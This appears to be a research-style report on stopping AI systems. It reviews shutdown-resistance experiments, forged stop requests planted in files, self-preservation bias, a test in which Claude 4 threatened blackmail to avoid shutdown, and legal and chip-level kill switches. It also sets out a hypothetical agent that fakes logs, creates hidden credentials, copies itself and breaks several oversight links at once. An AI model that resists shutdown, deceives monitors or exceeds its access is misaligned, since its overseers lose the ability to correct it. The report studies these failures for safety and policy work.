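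| POST | It has no preference between runs of different lengths, and resisting always costs it something | People notice reckless behaviour in time and retrain the agent | Several independent switches exist, so that the agent can't block them all by accident |
| Absolute priority for the stop command | It ranks obedience above any task without chasing tiny improvements in it | People give the command when it is needed | The agent can't keep the command from arriving |
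| Shutdown as the goal | It wants to be switched off and will work for it | People don't reward threats with shutdown | The agent can't reach it before the work is done |

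## Do today's models stop when told to?

Without such designs, a language model's response to a stop request depends on its general training and its instructions. In experiments up to October 2026, most recent models stopped most of the time. How often they stopped depended on the wording of the request, where it appeared and whether the model could check who sent it.

### Maths problems and a shutdown notice

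Much of the current debate began with an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group. They first reported it in 2025 and published a revised version in 2026. As Thorstad describes it, they gave thirteen models a list of maths problems to solve one at a time. Partway through, they showed the model a notice that asking for the next problem would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

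Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown, though not equally in every model. A user message telling the models to comply with shutdown lowered resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the message added that they should comply even if this interfered with their task. It fell to 2% only when the message gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction". *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) cites a resistance rate of up to 97% from the same study, even with an explicit instruction to allow shutdown. Schlatter and colleagues varied both the wording and the position of the instruction, so no single figure represents the whole study.

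Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, ran a similar experiment in 2025 to find out why models resisted. When they told Gemini 2.5 Pro in advance to comply, it did so at once in 84% of runs. In the rest, it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to finish the task or save its progress. Sometimes it did nothing, apparently as a way of accepting the shutdown, but the test counted this as a failure.

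The researchers then told Gemini that shutdown took precedence over everything else, and that it should allow the shutdown by asking for the next problem as usual. Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs. The same instructions removed the resistance in o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini. All three models still complied when the researchers added to the message that a newer model would replace them.

Thorstad concludes that the original result is not strong evidence of resistance when both the request and the reasons for it are clear. That seems right for these models and this task. But 1,000 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. The remedy also works only if someone wrote the right instruction before the emergency.

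### 63,000 stop requests during ordinary work

Biyani and colleagues built ShutdownMod, a test that can insert a stop request into almost any recorded task. They took 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections. In SWE-bench Verified, agents try to fix bugs in real software. In Terminal-Bench 2, they carry out tasks on a command line. SWE-chat contains recordings of developers working with coding agents.

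In each trial, the researchers replayed a recording up to some point, inserted the request and looked at what the model did next. They tested seven models with six requests at ten points in each of the 150 recordings, for a total of 63,000 trials. The test software blocked any command a model tried to run, so these trials did not interrupt live programs.

All six requests told the agent to stop immediately. One was a plain order, and the others cited an emergency halt by a human overseer, a production failure that needed the agent's resources, a scheduled shutdown, the cancellation of the task, or a warning that the agent had used 95% of its token budget. (Tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes.) The agent could stop, postpone, refuse, or ask to verify who had sent the request.

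The table gives the percentage of replies in which a model postponed or refused the shutdown, or tried to carry on working.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
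| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| All seven | 0.8 | 3.6 | 1.4 |

These rates leave out replies that neither stopped nor did any work, such as empty ones. On Terminal-Bench 2, such replies made up another 6.0%, so the models registered a stop about 90% of the time, though DeepSeek did so only 71.5% of the time. An empty reply isn't resistance, but it leaves the run going if the operator is relying on the agent to end it.

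The wording of the request mattered a lot for some models. On Terminal-Bench 2, Qwen failed to comply with 27% of production-failure messages but only 2% of cancellations. On SWE-chat, its failure rate was highest for the plain order to stop, at 18%. Some of these failures were probably due to confusion, since in nearly half of all failures on that order in SWE-chat, the agent wrote that it accepted the order but then chose the command to postpone.

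Biyani and colleagues also gave 19 models a plain order to stop during 50 SWE-bench tasks. The models had no way to check who sent it. Seven complied every time, including Anthropic's Opus 5, but Anthropic's Sonnet 5 didn't comply in 44% of the tasks. The small Qwen 3.5 9B didn't comply in 78%. A good result for one model is therefore weak evidence about the same company's other models.

### Checking who sent the request

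If an agent obeys every stop message, anyone who can get it to read one can disable it. In ShutdownMod, the operator therefore digitally signs each stop request with a secret key, and the agent's instructions include a short code that identifies that key. If the agent asks, a separate program checks whether the signature is genuine. Checking is optional, and an agent that stops without checking still counts as complying.

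Biyani and colleagues had sent the same six requests as plain text before adding the signature. They reported that Fable 5's non-compliance rate on Terminal-Bench 2 was 23% with plain text and 0% with the signature. This exaggerates the improvement, because only the plain-text runs counted replies that neither stopped nor did any work as non-compliant. If every reply that didn't register a stop counts as non-compliant in both sets of runs, the rate is 23% with plain text and about 6% with the signature.

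The next table uses this stricter count for Terminal-Bench 2. Its last two columns compare genuine and false versions of the emergency halt.

| Model | Did not stop, signature available | Did not stop, no signature | Did not stop for a genuine emergency halt, no signature | Stopped for a false emergency halt, no signature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 26.1% | 47.5% | 18% | 0 of 32 |
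| Kimi K3 | 5.9% | 29.1% | 0% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 6.1% | 23.0% | 4% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.6% | 7.3% | 0% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.5% | 6.7% | 0% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.2% | 4.0% | 0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 0% | 12 of 32 |

Six of the seven models stopped more often when a signature was available. The seventh, DeepSeek, stopped much less often, mainly because in many replies it neither stopped nor did any work. The extra instructions may have caused these failures.

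It is unclear how much the signature itself helped. GPT-5.6-Sol stopped in 99.7% of the Terminal-Bench 2 trials but confirmed the sender in only 7%. The version with signatures also named a trusted operator and included a reminder that the request was signed, and these details may have been enough to reassure the agent.

Confirming the sender doesn't guarantee a stop either. On SWE-chat, the non-compliance rate was about 1.1% after a successful check and 2% otherwise. Successful checks preceded 61% of the non-compliant replies because they took place in 74% of all SWE-chat trials. In one SWE-bench trial, Kimi confirmed that a scheduled shutdown was genuine but postponed it because its fix was "complete and unsubmitted".

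### False stop requests

Biyani and colleagues also tested whether agents stop when they shouldn't, by planting the emergency-halt message in data that the agents read during Terminal-Bench 2 tasks, such as spreadsheets, code files and database results. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which obeyed 96% of genuine requests sent without a signature, also stopped for 26 of the 32 planted ones. Qwen stopped for none of the planted requests but ignored or put off nearly half of the genuine ones. Biyani and colleagues conclude that agents with no way to check the sender trade one failure for the other.

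The trade-off looks weaker when genuine and false requests use the same wording. All the false requests used the emergency halt, whereas the overall rates for genuine requests average six messages. With the emergency halt alone, Fable 5 stopped for 96% of genuine requests and 1 of 32 false ones. Kimi and DeepSeek each stopped for every genuine request and 5 of 32 false ones. These models could apparently often distinguish a message addressed to them from text in a file, even without a signature.

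Fable 5's high failure rate without signatures came largely from the token-budget warning, which failed to stop it 70% of the time. An operator could avoid many of these failures by choosing a different message. But the false requests were few and fairly crude, and an attacker could write more persuasive ones.

### Asking an agent to stop, or forcing it

Munirathinam tested whether agents checking the health of a server would stop when they received a message to halt after their first or second command. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, stopped in none of 40 trials. They never mentioned the message when it appeared at the end of a command's output. They always acknowledged it when it arrived in the conversation, but finished the remaining work. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials, even though the message was in a command's output.

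An agent that ignores a halt message would fail Munirathinam's test, which treats a message in a command's output as genuine, but pass Biyani and colleagues' test, which treats a message in a file as false. An agent needs a way to know who may stop it and how that person will send the order.

In a second experiment, Munirathinam compared asking models to stop with forcing them to. Six models worked on a simulated task, and a request alone stopped them in 28 of 120 trials. Munirathinam then changed the program that runs the agent to end the run as soon as the halt message appeared. Unsurprisingly, this stopped all 120 trials, because stopping no longer depended on the model.

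The program also caused no unwanted stops in 60 trials without a halt message, but those trials contained only harmless data. A program that reacts to certain words would also react to a forged halt message containing them, so a forced stop also needs a check on who sent the message.

### Does the work survive an interruption?

People sometimes want to hurry or redirect a model rather than shut it down. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (Wu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) reports experiments that interrupted models while they reasoned about maths and programming problems. The experiments mainly used models with downloadable weights, because most companies' services don't let outsiders intervene partway through the reasoning.

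When the researchers cut the reasoning short and demanded an answer, the models generally did better the longer they had worked. So a good deal of the unfinished work was still useful. But when interrupted early on a hard problem, some models kept reasoning inside the answer, which could become ten times as long as usual. In programming tasks, the extra reasoning sometimes appeared as comments in the code.

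Asking a model to hurry worked well on easy problems. On harder ones, some models stopped reasoning almost immediately and answered wrongly, which the researchers call "panic". Accuracy fell by up to 30%.

Corrections reduced accuracy the most, by up to 60% when they came late. For example, a message partway through the model's work might change the lowest score that a programming problem allowed from 0 to 1. Models often treated the correction as suspect and went back to the original problem, even though they had been instructed to expect updates.

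Adding a sentence in the model's voice, saying that it had verified the update, solved this on the easier maths problems but only partly on the harder ones. This resembles the authority problem in ShutdownMod, except that the model distrusts a correction instead of an order to stop. A model can therefore accept an interruption and still do the wrong thing afterwards.

### Unfinished work or self-preservation?

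Schlatter's team and the DeepMind researchers agree that models in the maths experiment resisted shutdown mostly to finish the task, not to survive. The revised paper's title, *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*, reflects this explanation. When the DeepMind researchers sent the shutdown order after the model had finished its task, all three models complied every time.

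ShutdownMod's results are also consistent with models resisting in order to finish something useful. With signatures available, cancelling the task produced the least non-compliance in all three collections. Non-compliance on SWE-bench also rose from 0.3% near the start of a recording to 1.2% near the end, where more agents said they were nearly finished.

Unfinished work explains only part of the non-compliance. On Terminal-Bench 2, the most common reason given was that the request looked suspicious (39% of non-compliant replies), followed by putting the task first (22%). On SWE-bench, about half of the non-compliant replies gave no reason. These are the models' own explanations, sorted by another AI model, and may not be the real causes.

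Pressure to finish also affects whether agents stop on their own. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests whether they halt a multi-stage analysis when a necessary earlier step has failed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra halted correctly in 23% of such cases. Telling it that a justified stop counted as completing the task raised this to 79%, but when it should have continued, it did so 67% of the time, down from 82%. Even with this instruction, 12 of the 13 agents tested halted correctly less than half the time.

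Some alignment researchers aren't reassured by the explanation that models resist shutdown in order to finish their work, since Omohundro's chess robot would resist for the same kind of reason. An agent that concludes during each new task that it should stay on could be nearly as dangerous as one that always wants to survive.

The reply is that people can control a goal they supply in the instructions. If one sentence gives shutdown priority, they can always include it, whereas an agent with a persistent goal of its own might ignore it. Critics answer that no one can write a sentence for every harmful shortcut, and that training on longer tasks may make models more likely to persist until they finish. Grok 4 resisted shutdown 67% of the time after a fairly clear instruction, which supports the critics, but only 2% of the time after a stronger one, which supports the reply.

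*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) looked for self-preservation more directly by asking 23 models whether a company should replace one AI system with a slightly better one. Each model answered the question twice, once as the system in use and once as its possible replacement.

The researchers counted how often a model favoured keeping the old system when it was given that role, but favoured the replacement when it was given the replacement's role. This happened in more than 40% of scenarios for 13 of the models. The rate was 61% for GPT-5.2 and 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Rates were highest when the replacement was only slightly better, and they fell when models reasoned for longer.

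The result shows that the model favors whichever system it is playing, but not necessarily because it wants to survive. A model that argues for its assigned side, as a salesperson would, gives the same pattern of answers. Recommending against an upgrade is also different from disobeying an order to stop. The finding still matters if a company lets a model advise on its own replacement.

Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, compared 24 models in 904 simulated situations covering honesty, safety, acceptance of oversight and other behaviours. Models that did well on one behaviour usually did well on the rest. Self-preservation was the exception, as its scores tended to fall as general alignment rose. A good overall safety score may therefore be a poor guide to how a model responds to being shut down.

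### Tests that look like tests

A model may comply because it suspects a test, or resist because it thinks resisting is part of the puzzle. In the DeepMind experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning showed signs of the second motive. In 89% of the runs where it failed to comply despite an advance warning, its reasoning included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge.

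Biyani and colleagues asked two other AI models to estimate how likely each transcript was to be from a test. The estimates averaged 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench 2. SWE-chat averaged 0.43 before the stop request appeared and 0.79 with it included. Real conversations from a separate collection averaged 0.81, so the SWE-chat trials looked about as natural as ordinary use. This makes SWE-chat's 1.4% non-compliance rate a somewhat more believable guide to coding work, though the models under test may have detected signs of a test that the judges missed.

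As with the maths problems, little was at stake in these coding tasks. The trials also start only when the stop request arrives, so an agent that had already persuaded its operator never to send one would get a perfect score.

According to Thorstad, in a 2025 Anthropic experiment, Claude 4 could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Before receiving any order to stop, it threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Because the situation was invented, the experiment doesn't show how often a model would do this in real use.

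ShutdownMod also covers only goals that someone gives the model in its instructions. A model that picked up a harmful goal during training might resist more. To find out, Biyani and colleagues suggest running the same test on models deliberately trained to be misaligned.

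## Who can stop a running system, and how quickly?

If an agent ignores an order to stop, or never receives one, people have to stop it from outside. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University, sets out six steps for doing this in the United States, from monitoring the system to cutting off its electricity. It concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power quickly.

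The example here is a moderately dangerous system, because officials might disregard the legal obstacles if civilisation were threatened. A mid-sized company licenses a leading AI model, trains it further for commercial cyber operations and runs the resulting agent on rented data-centre capacity. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and then starts extracting payments that it calls consulting fees.

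### Six steps to stop one agent

The model's developer and the company that uses the agent are responsible for monitoring it. Here the agent supplies false logs, so the company's own monitoring shows nothing unusual. Monitoring can also fail because nobody is paying enough attention.

Once people notice the problem, the developer or a cloud provider can disconnect the agent from the network and revoke its credentials (the passwords and digital keys that let it use accounts). But the agent has been creating new credentials under the company's verified billing account, and nobody has a complete list of them. Colgan and colleagues note that agents in tests have already acquired and used credentials their operators didn't know about.

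The developer could shut down the model itself if it runs only on the developer's servers, but in this example the licence gives the developer no control over the modified agent or the machines it runs on. Copies may also be running elsewhere, and a developer that has published a model's weights can't recall the copies people have downloaded. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, therefore suggests setting a warning threshold at the point where a model is so capable that no off-switch would be feasible once its weights had spread.

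A legal order to delete a model has a similar weakness. As Perez points out, an outsider can't easily confirm that no copy remains. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete face-recognition models it had built from users' photos without proper consent. The commission relied on the company's sworn statement that it had deleted them.

The data centre's operator could switch off the machines, but may be unwilling or unreachable, or the agent may have compromised the operator's systems. A court could order a reluctant operator to act, though that takes time. Officials also have to find the right building. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the possible sites are smaller, more numerous and harder to spot than the sites used to train leading models.

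Officials could instead try to make network companies cut the site off from the internet. They would have to reach every company that carries its traffic, because the agent could keep operating through a single missed connection. Colgan and colleagues consider the available legal powers unsuitable, untested or both. Voluntary cooperation can help, as it did against Conficker, a computer worm that began spreading in 2008. Security companies, internet registries and service providers formed a group to contain it, but Perez quotes a participant who said that nobody could force the members to do anything, because they would have quit.

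The last step is for a utility or grid operator to cut the electricity. This is the least precise and most costly step, and it may not stop the agent. In two recent events, data centres that lost their grid connection kept running on backup power. The order would therefore have to cover backup power too, which would probably require help from the data-centre operator who had failed to act earlier. The agent might also be using computers in another country by then. Even a successful power cut can corrupt the logs that investigators need, and it doesn't reverse payments the agent has already made.

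A capable agent could cause several of the six steps to fail at once. For example, it might use false logs to convince the developer, the data centre and a judge that nothing was wrong. It could also persuade or threaten the people who would otherwise order a shutdown. The chance of all six steps failing could therefore be higher than if the failures were independent. If each step failed 30% of the time, independently of the others, all six would fail in only about 1 in 1,400 cases.

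The analysis covers only agents that can't quickly set themselves up elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues think cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can move faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

### A real stop in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government caused a model-level shutdown within hours. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9. Fable was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, but with filters that sent requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Only a small group of security and infrastructure organisations could use Mythos.

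On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those who worked for the company. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down.

The order was an export-control measure that cited national-security authorities. The government cited a demonstrated way of bypassing Fable's safeguards, but it didn't publish the order or disclose a specific national-security finding. Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

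Anthropic then trained a filter that blocked the demonstrated bypass, and the government checked the fix. Access returned in stages, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on July 1, 19 days after the order.

This stop was quick because Anthropic controlled access to the models and complied. The models did not resist. A published model, or the modified agent in the Brown example, would have been much harder to withdraw. The order also stopped the models only indirectly, since a company able to check nationality could have kept both running for Americans.

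### Switches built into chips

Most of the later steps depend on finding the machines an agent is using. A switch inside the chips could avoid this by making them stop unless someone regularly renews their permission to run. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes placing thousands of small "security blocks" throughout each AI chip. Each block would control a simple but essential operation, such as adding numbers or routing data.

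When the chip powers on, every block has a usage allowance of zero. To raise it, the block generates a random number and sends it to an authoriser, who could be a national regulator. The authoriser uses a secret key to produce a licence for that number, and the block checks that the licence is genuine before raising its allowance. Each operation uses one unit of the allowance. At zero, the block stops working until it receives another licence. Old licences can't be reused because the block generates a new number for each request.

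A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, only 0.5% of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. To use each chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of its 10,000 blocks without damaging the circuits around them, whereas one successful attack is enough to defeat most computer security.

The switch would be slow, though, because the chips keep running until their allowance is used up. Petrie suggests issuing licences that last for days, so that a broken internet connection doesn't shut down legitimate users' chips. And because the allowance counts operations rather than hours, an agent that ran a chip at a tenth of its normal speed could make one day's allowance last ten days. Combining the switch with a power cut would stop the chips sooner. The allowance returns to zero when a chip restarts, so even a brief loss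 of power would keep the chip off until it received a new licence.

The authoriser's keys would become an obvious target. Someone who stole them could issue unlimited licences, and someone who destroyed every copy could permanently disable the chips. Petrie's remedies include keeping backups in several places and requiring several independent parties to approve each licence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* warns of another danger, that a misaligned AI might use an off-switch to shut down other AI systems.

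Petrie's main aim is to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. Doing so would seriously hinder a secret training project, but a single rogue agent might need far fewer chips. The proposal also does not specify how the authoriser would decide when to refuse a licence, so the people in charge would still have to recognise the danger.

Switches built into chips won't be available soon. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes such controls as largely theoretical and quotes Petrie's warning that new hardware takes years to design and longer to replace what people already use. Cloud companies can already refuse service to a customer, but the customer can move to a provider in a less regulated country. Refusing service also has no effect on people who own their machines.

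### What makes a stop safe

In July 2013 an engineer parked an oil train for the night on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic. The hand brakes alone weren't strong enough to hold the train, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down. The air pressure slowly leaked away, and the train rolled into the town, where it derailed and burned, killing 47 people.

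Perez uses this disaster to show that stopping a machine is safe only if the machine ends up in a safe state. Perez also compares escalators, chemical plants, railways and AI agents, and finds that other kinds of stop also need a set order of steps, coordination between people, and rules for restarting.

An escalator is the simplest case because anyone can see the danger and press the button, and stopping is usually safe. But people have to know that they may press it. After the fatal accident near Boston in February 2026, the transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders to use the emergency buttons. When the same escalator trapped another person in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. The campaign plausibly made the difference, though one case can't show that it did.

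Trained operators and automatic systems bring a chemical plant to a safe state in a planned sequence, because a sudden halt could release the heat, pressure and reacting materials inside it. But a person or sensor has to recognise the danger before the sequence can begin. At a DuPont plant in Texas in 2014, control-room staff received several high-pressure alarms but blamed a familiar fault, and a toxic gas release killed four workers.

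Stopping one train affects the others on the line, so drivers, signallers and controllers have to coordinate. On current London Underground trains, a passenger who pulls the alarm between stations only alerts the driver, who can carry on to the next platform, where people can get out safely. Passengers need to know this. At Holland Park station in 2013, smoke filled a carriage and passengers pulled the alarm. They saw little response and couldn't open the doors, so about thirteen climbed out onto the track.

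AI agents combine these difficulties, and may also try to avoid being stopped. Suppose a bakery wants to stop the agent that orders its flour. If the bakery shuts down the model, orders the agent has already sent will still go through. If it blocks one payment service, the agent's program may try another. If it shuts down the server where that program runs, someone or something could restart the program elsewhere. A safer sequence might be to block all payments, save the logs, cancel pending orders and then end the program, while a person takes over ordering for the next day's baking. The bakery would need help from its bank, its suppliers and perhaps two or three technology companies.

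Perez also describes an agent that didn't check who was giving the order. It deleted its files and gave its administrative privileges to a stranger who had merely changed his display name to match the owner's.

Perez's model for restarting a halted system is the return of the Boeing 737 MAX. After two fatal crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the aircraft in March 2019, before anyone had established the cause. The order set no return date, and the agency lifted it in November 2020 after specifying the repairs each aircraft needed before flying again. Perez found no AI law with a comparable procedure. The return of Fable 5 followed a similar pattern of fixing, checking and gradual reopening, but no AI law required this.

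### How often does anyone stop a harmful system?

Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near-harms. Two language models from different companies independently classified 1,400 incidents. Perez resolved their disagreements using a procedure fixed in advance, and left out 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental. In 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents (about 80%), nobody and nothing stopped the system.

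| What stopped the system | Incidents |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 972 |
| A private decision, such as a company withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 |

In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, someone could have stopped the system but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but the legal authority (506 cases) or the technology (126 cases) was missing. But for agents, the systems that matter most here, technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases, so a law that lets officials order a stop would not be enough.

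The 80% figure probably makes stopping look rarer than it is, because a harm that someone quietly prevented is less likely to reach the database. Some harms are also over in an instant, and Perez doesn't count a later withdrawal as a stop. For instance, Perez recorded no stop when a security robot hit a child in a shopping mall, even though the mall took its robots out of service within days.

Some of the classifications are uncertain too. Before Perez resolved their disagreements, the two models agreed in 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether anyone could have stopped it. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed and changed five of them. The finding that legal authority was usually missing depends partly on a rule that harms from deepfakes and similar content count as legal gaps. Perez used this rule to settle 78 contested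 cases. If those cases were counted as technical gaps instead, the legal share would fall from 80% to 68%.

Of the 1,213 incidents, only 120 involved agents, and only two involved a system that resisted being stopped. The study supports the view that institutions are poorly prepared to stop AI, but it offers very little evidence about how they would cope with a capable agent that resisted.

### What the law requires

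Perez also reviewed forty laws, standards, company policies and other instruments that govern AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop something, and only three of those provide a way to stop a system in operation: the EU's AI Act, an older Korean law on digital services and Vietnam's AI law. The other four have narrower aims, such as making a company suspend a service that breaks content rules. Perez counted enacted laws, including several not yet in force.

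| Law | Who can stop a running system | Main limitation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The people overseeing a high-risk system, or the organisation using it | No public authority can use the stop button |
| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, Article 60 | Developers, service providers or users, at the request of the head of any central government agency | No single agency is responsible, and nobody has to build the shutdown function |
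| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, Article 12 | Developers and providers, on their own initiative or when a state agency requires it | The power depends on a serious incident |

Under Article 14 of the EU law, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar, so that it halts "in a safe state". The developer must provide this function, but the law doesn't define a safe state or specify the order of steps for reaching one. Under Article 26, an organisation using the system must suspend it if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed could create a risk.

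Public authorities in the EU have slower powers. They can require a company to fix a risky system or withdraw it from the market within a set period of up to 15 working days. The European Commission can also require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A company that refuses may be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Recalling a model is of limited use, though, if people have already downloaded its weights.

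Korea's law allows a faster response. The head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the recipient has to comply unless there is a good reason not to. But the government can only recommend that companies prepare for this, so an official could request a shutdown that the company had never built the means to carry out.

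None of the laws Perez reviewed covers the servers, chips or power supply that an agent runs on, which is where the last steps of the Brown ladder would have to work.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would go further in some respects. It would cover AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power at market prices. It would apply to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, including their affiliates' earnings. The Secretary of Homeland Security could revise these definitions every year.

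Covered companies would have to be able to stop the model from producing outputs, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. They would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. Four kinds of event would count as incidents:

- The system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut down.
- Its unintended conduct kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
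- It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

After determining that an incident had happened, the secretary could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then verify its compliance themselves. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could appeal to a federal court within 60 days, but a request for reconsideration would not suspend the order.

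Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. At the higher rate, 25 days of fines would equal a year's revenue from the system for a company that only just met the revenue threshold. The threat would be much weaker for the largest companies. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) points out that the scheme would still depend on the cooperation of private businesses.

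The bill's sponsors say it responds to the OpenAI incident of July 2026 and the withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) complains that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Anthropic's models. It isn't clear that the new power would cover either case. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing, and OpenAI's agents escaped during a test. Officials could argue that the test ended once the agents reached the open internet, but the bill's wording is unclear on this point. An emergency order would also require an incident that had already happened, and in Anthropic's case the government had shown a way around the safeguards but no resulting harm.

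The bill probably wouldn't help in the Brown example either. A mid-sized company is unlikely to earn $500 million a year from its agent, so it wouldn't be covered. The developer of the original model probably would be covered, but it doesn't control the agent. As Perez notes, the secretary couldn't send an order to the companies that supply the computing power, and the bill sets no conditions for restarting a system.

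Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the US House of Representatives on July 23. In early October it was still with a subcommittee and had no other sponsors.

### Why the UK government rejected a kill switch

In early September 2026, members of the House of Lords called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems, according to *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026). The government rejected the idea within days. The Cabinet Office said that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off", as reported in *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack by rogue AI* (Lloyd, 2026).

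The UK government's main argument against a kill switch was that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the model remained available elsewhere, or if someone abroad built another, according to Slashdot's summary of a BBC report, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, found the decision understandable. In his view, a single country can't operate such a switch without the cooperation of AI companies and everyone who runs the infrastructure, according to a Slovenian report, Monitor's *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026).

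The argument is strong against a switch that only blocks British users. It's weaker against a power over machines in Britain, because that power could still stop an agent running in a British data centre. The June withdrawal shows that one government can sometimes stop a model worldwide if it has authority over the company that runs it. The United States had that authority over Anthropic, but Britain has much less influence over a foreign developer.

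By December the government was also warning that Britain could lose access to the newest models if it passed an AI law alone, as Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*).

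## In which scenarios would limits and stops prevent a catastrophe?

Suppose a water company lets an AI agent control the pumps and treatment chemicals for a large city, and one day the agent starts to do something dangerous. For a stop to prevent a disaster, six things have to happen:

1. Someone notices the danger.
2. Someone with the authority to act decides to do so.
3. The order arrives in time.
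4. The agent complies, or someone forces it to stop.
5. No copy of the agent continues elsewhere.
6. Nobody restarts it before engineers have fixed the problem.

If each of these has a 90% chance of happening, independently of the others, the chance of all six is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. If each had a 99% chance, the chance of all six would be about 94%.

One way to get from 90% to 99% is to add backups. If the company has two independent ways to cut off the agent and each fails 10% of the time, both fail 1% of the time. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply the same arithmetic to techniques for making AI safe. If ten techniques fail independently, each 10% of the time, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. But if they all fail under the same conditions, they fail together once in ten cases, so nine of the ten add no protection.

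In an ordinary accident, the six links mostly fail for unrelated reasons, so a broken sensor doesn't also make a manager hesitate. But a system trying to stay on can break several links with one action. By giving false readings, it can hide the danger, leave the manager with no reason to act and gain time to copy itself. Colgan and colleagues describe the failure of every safeguard at once as "the situation an adversarial system would try to arrange" rather than as bad luck.

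Averages can hide this. Suppose one incident in ten involves a strategic system, and each link holds 9% of the time in those incidents and 99% of the time in the rest. Across all incidents, each link holds 90% of the time and stops succeed 85% of the time, which looks better than 53%. But stops succeed against the strategic system only about once in two million attempts. A good record of stopping careless systems is therefore weak evidence that people could stop a strategic one.

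### A careless agent on known hardware

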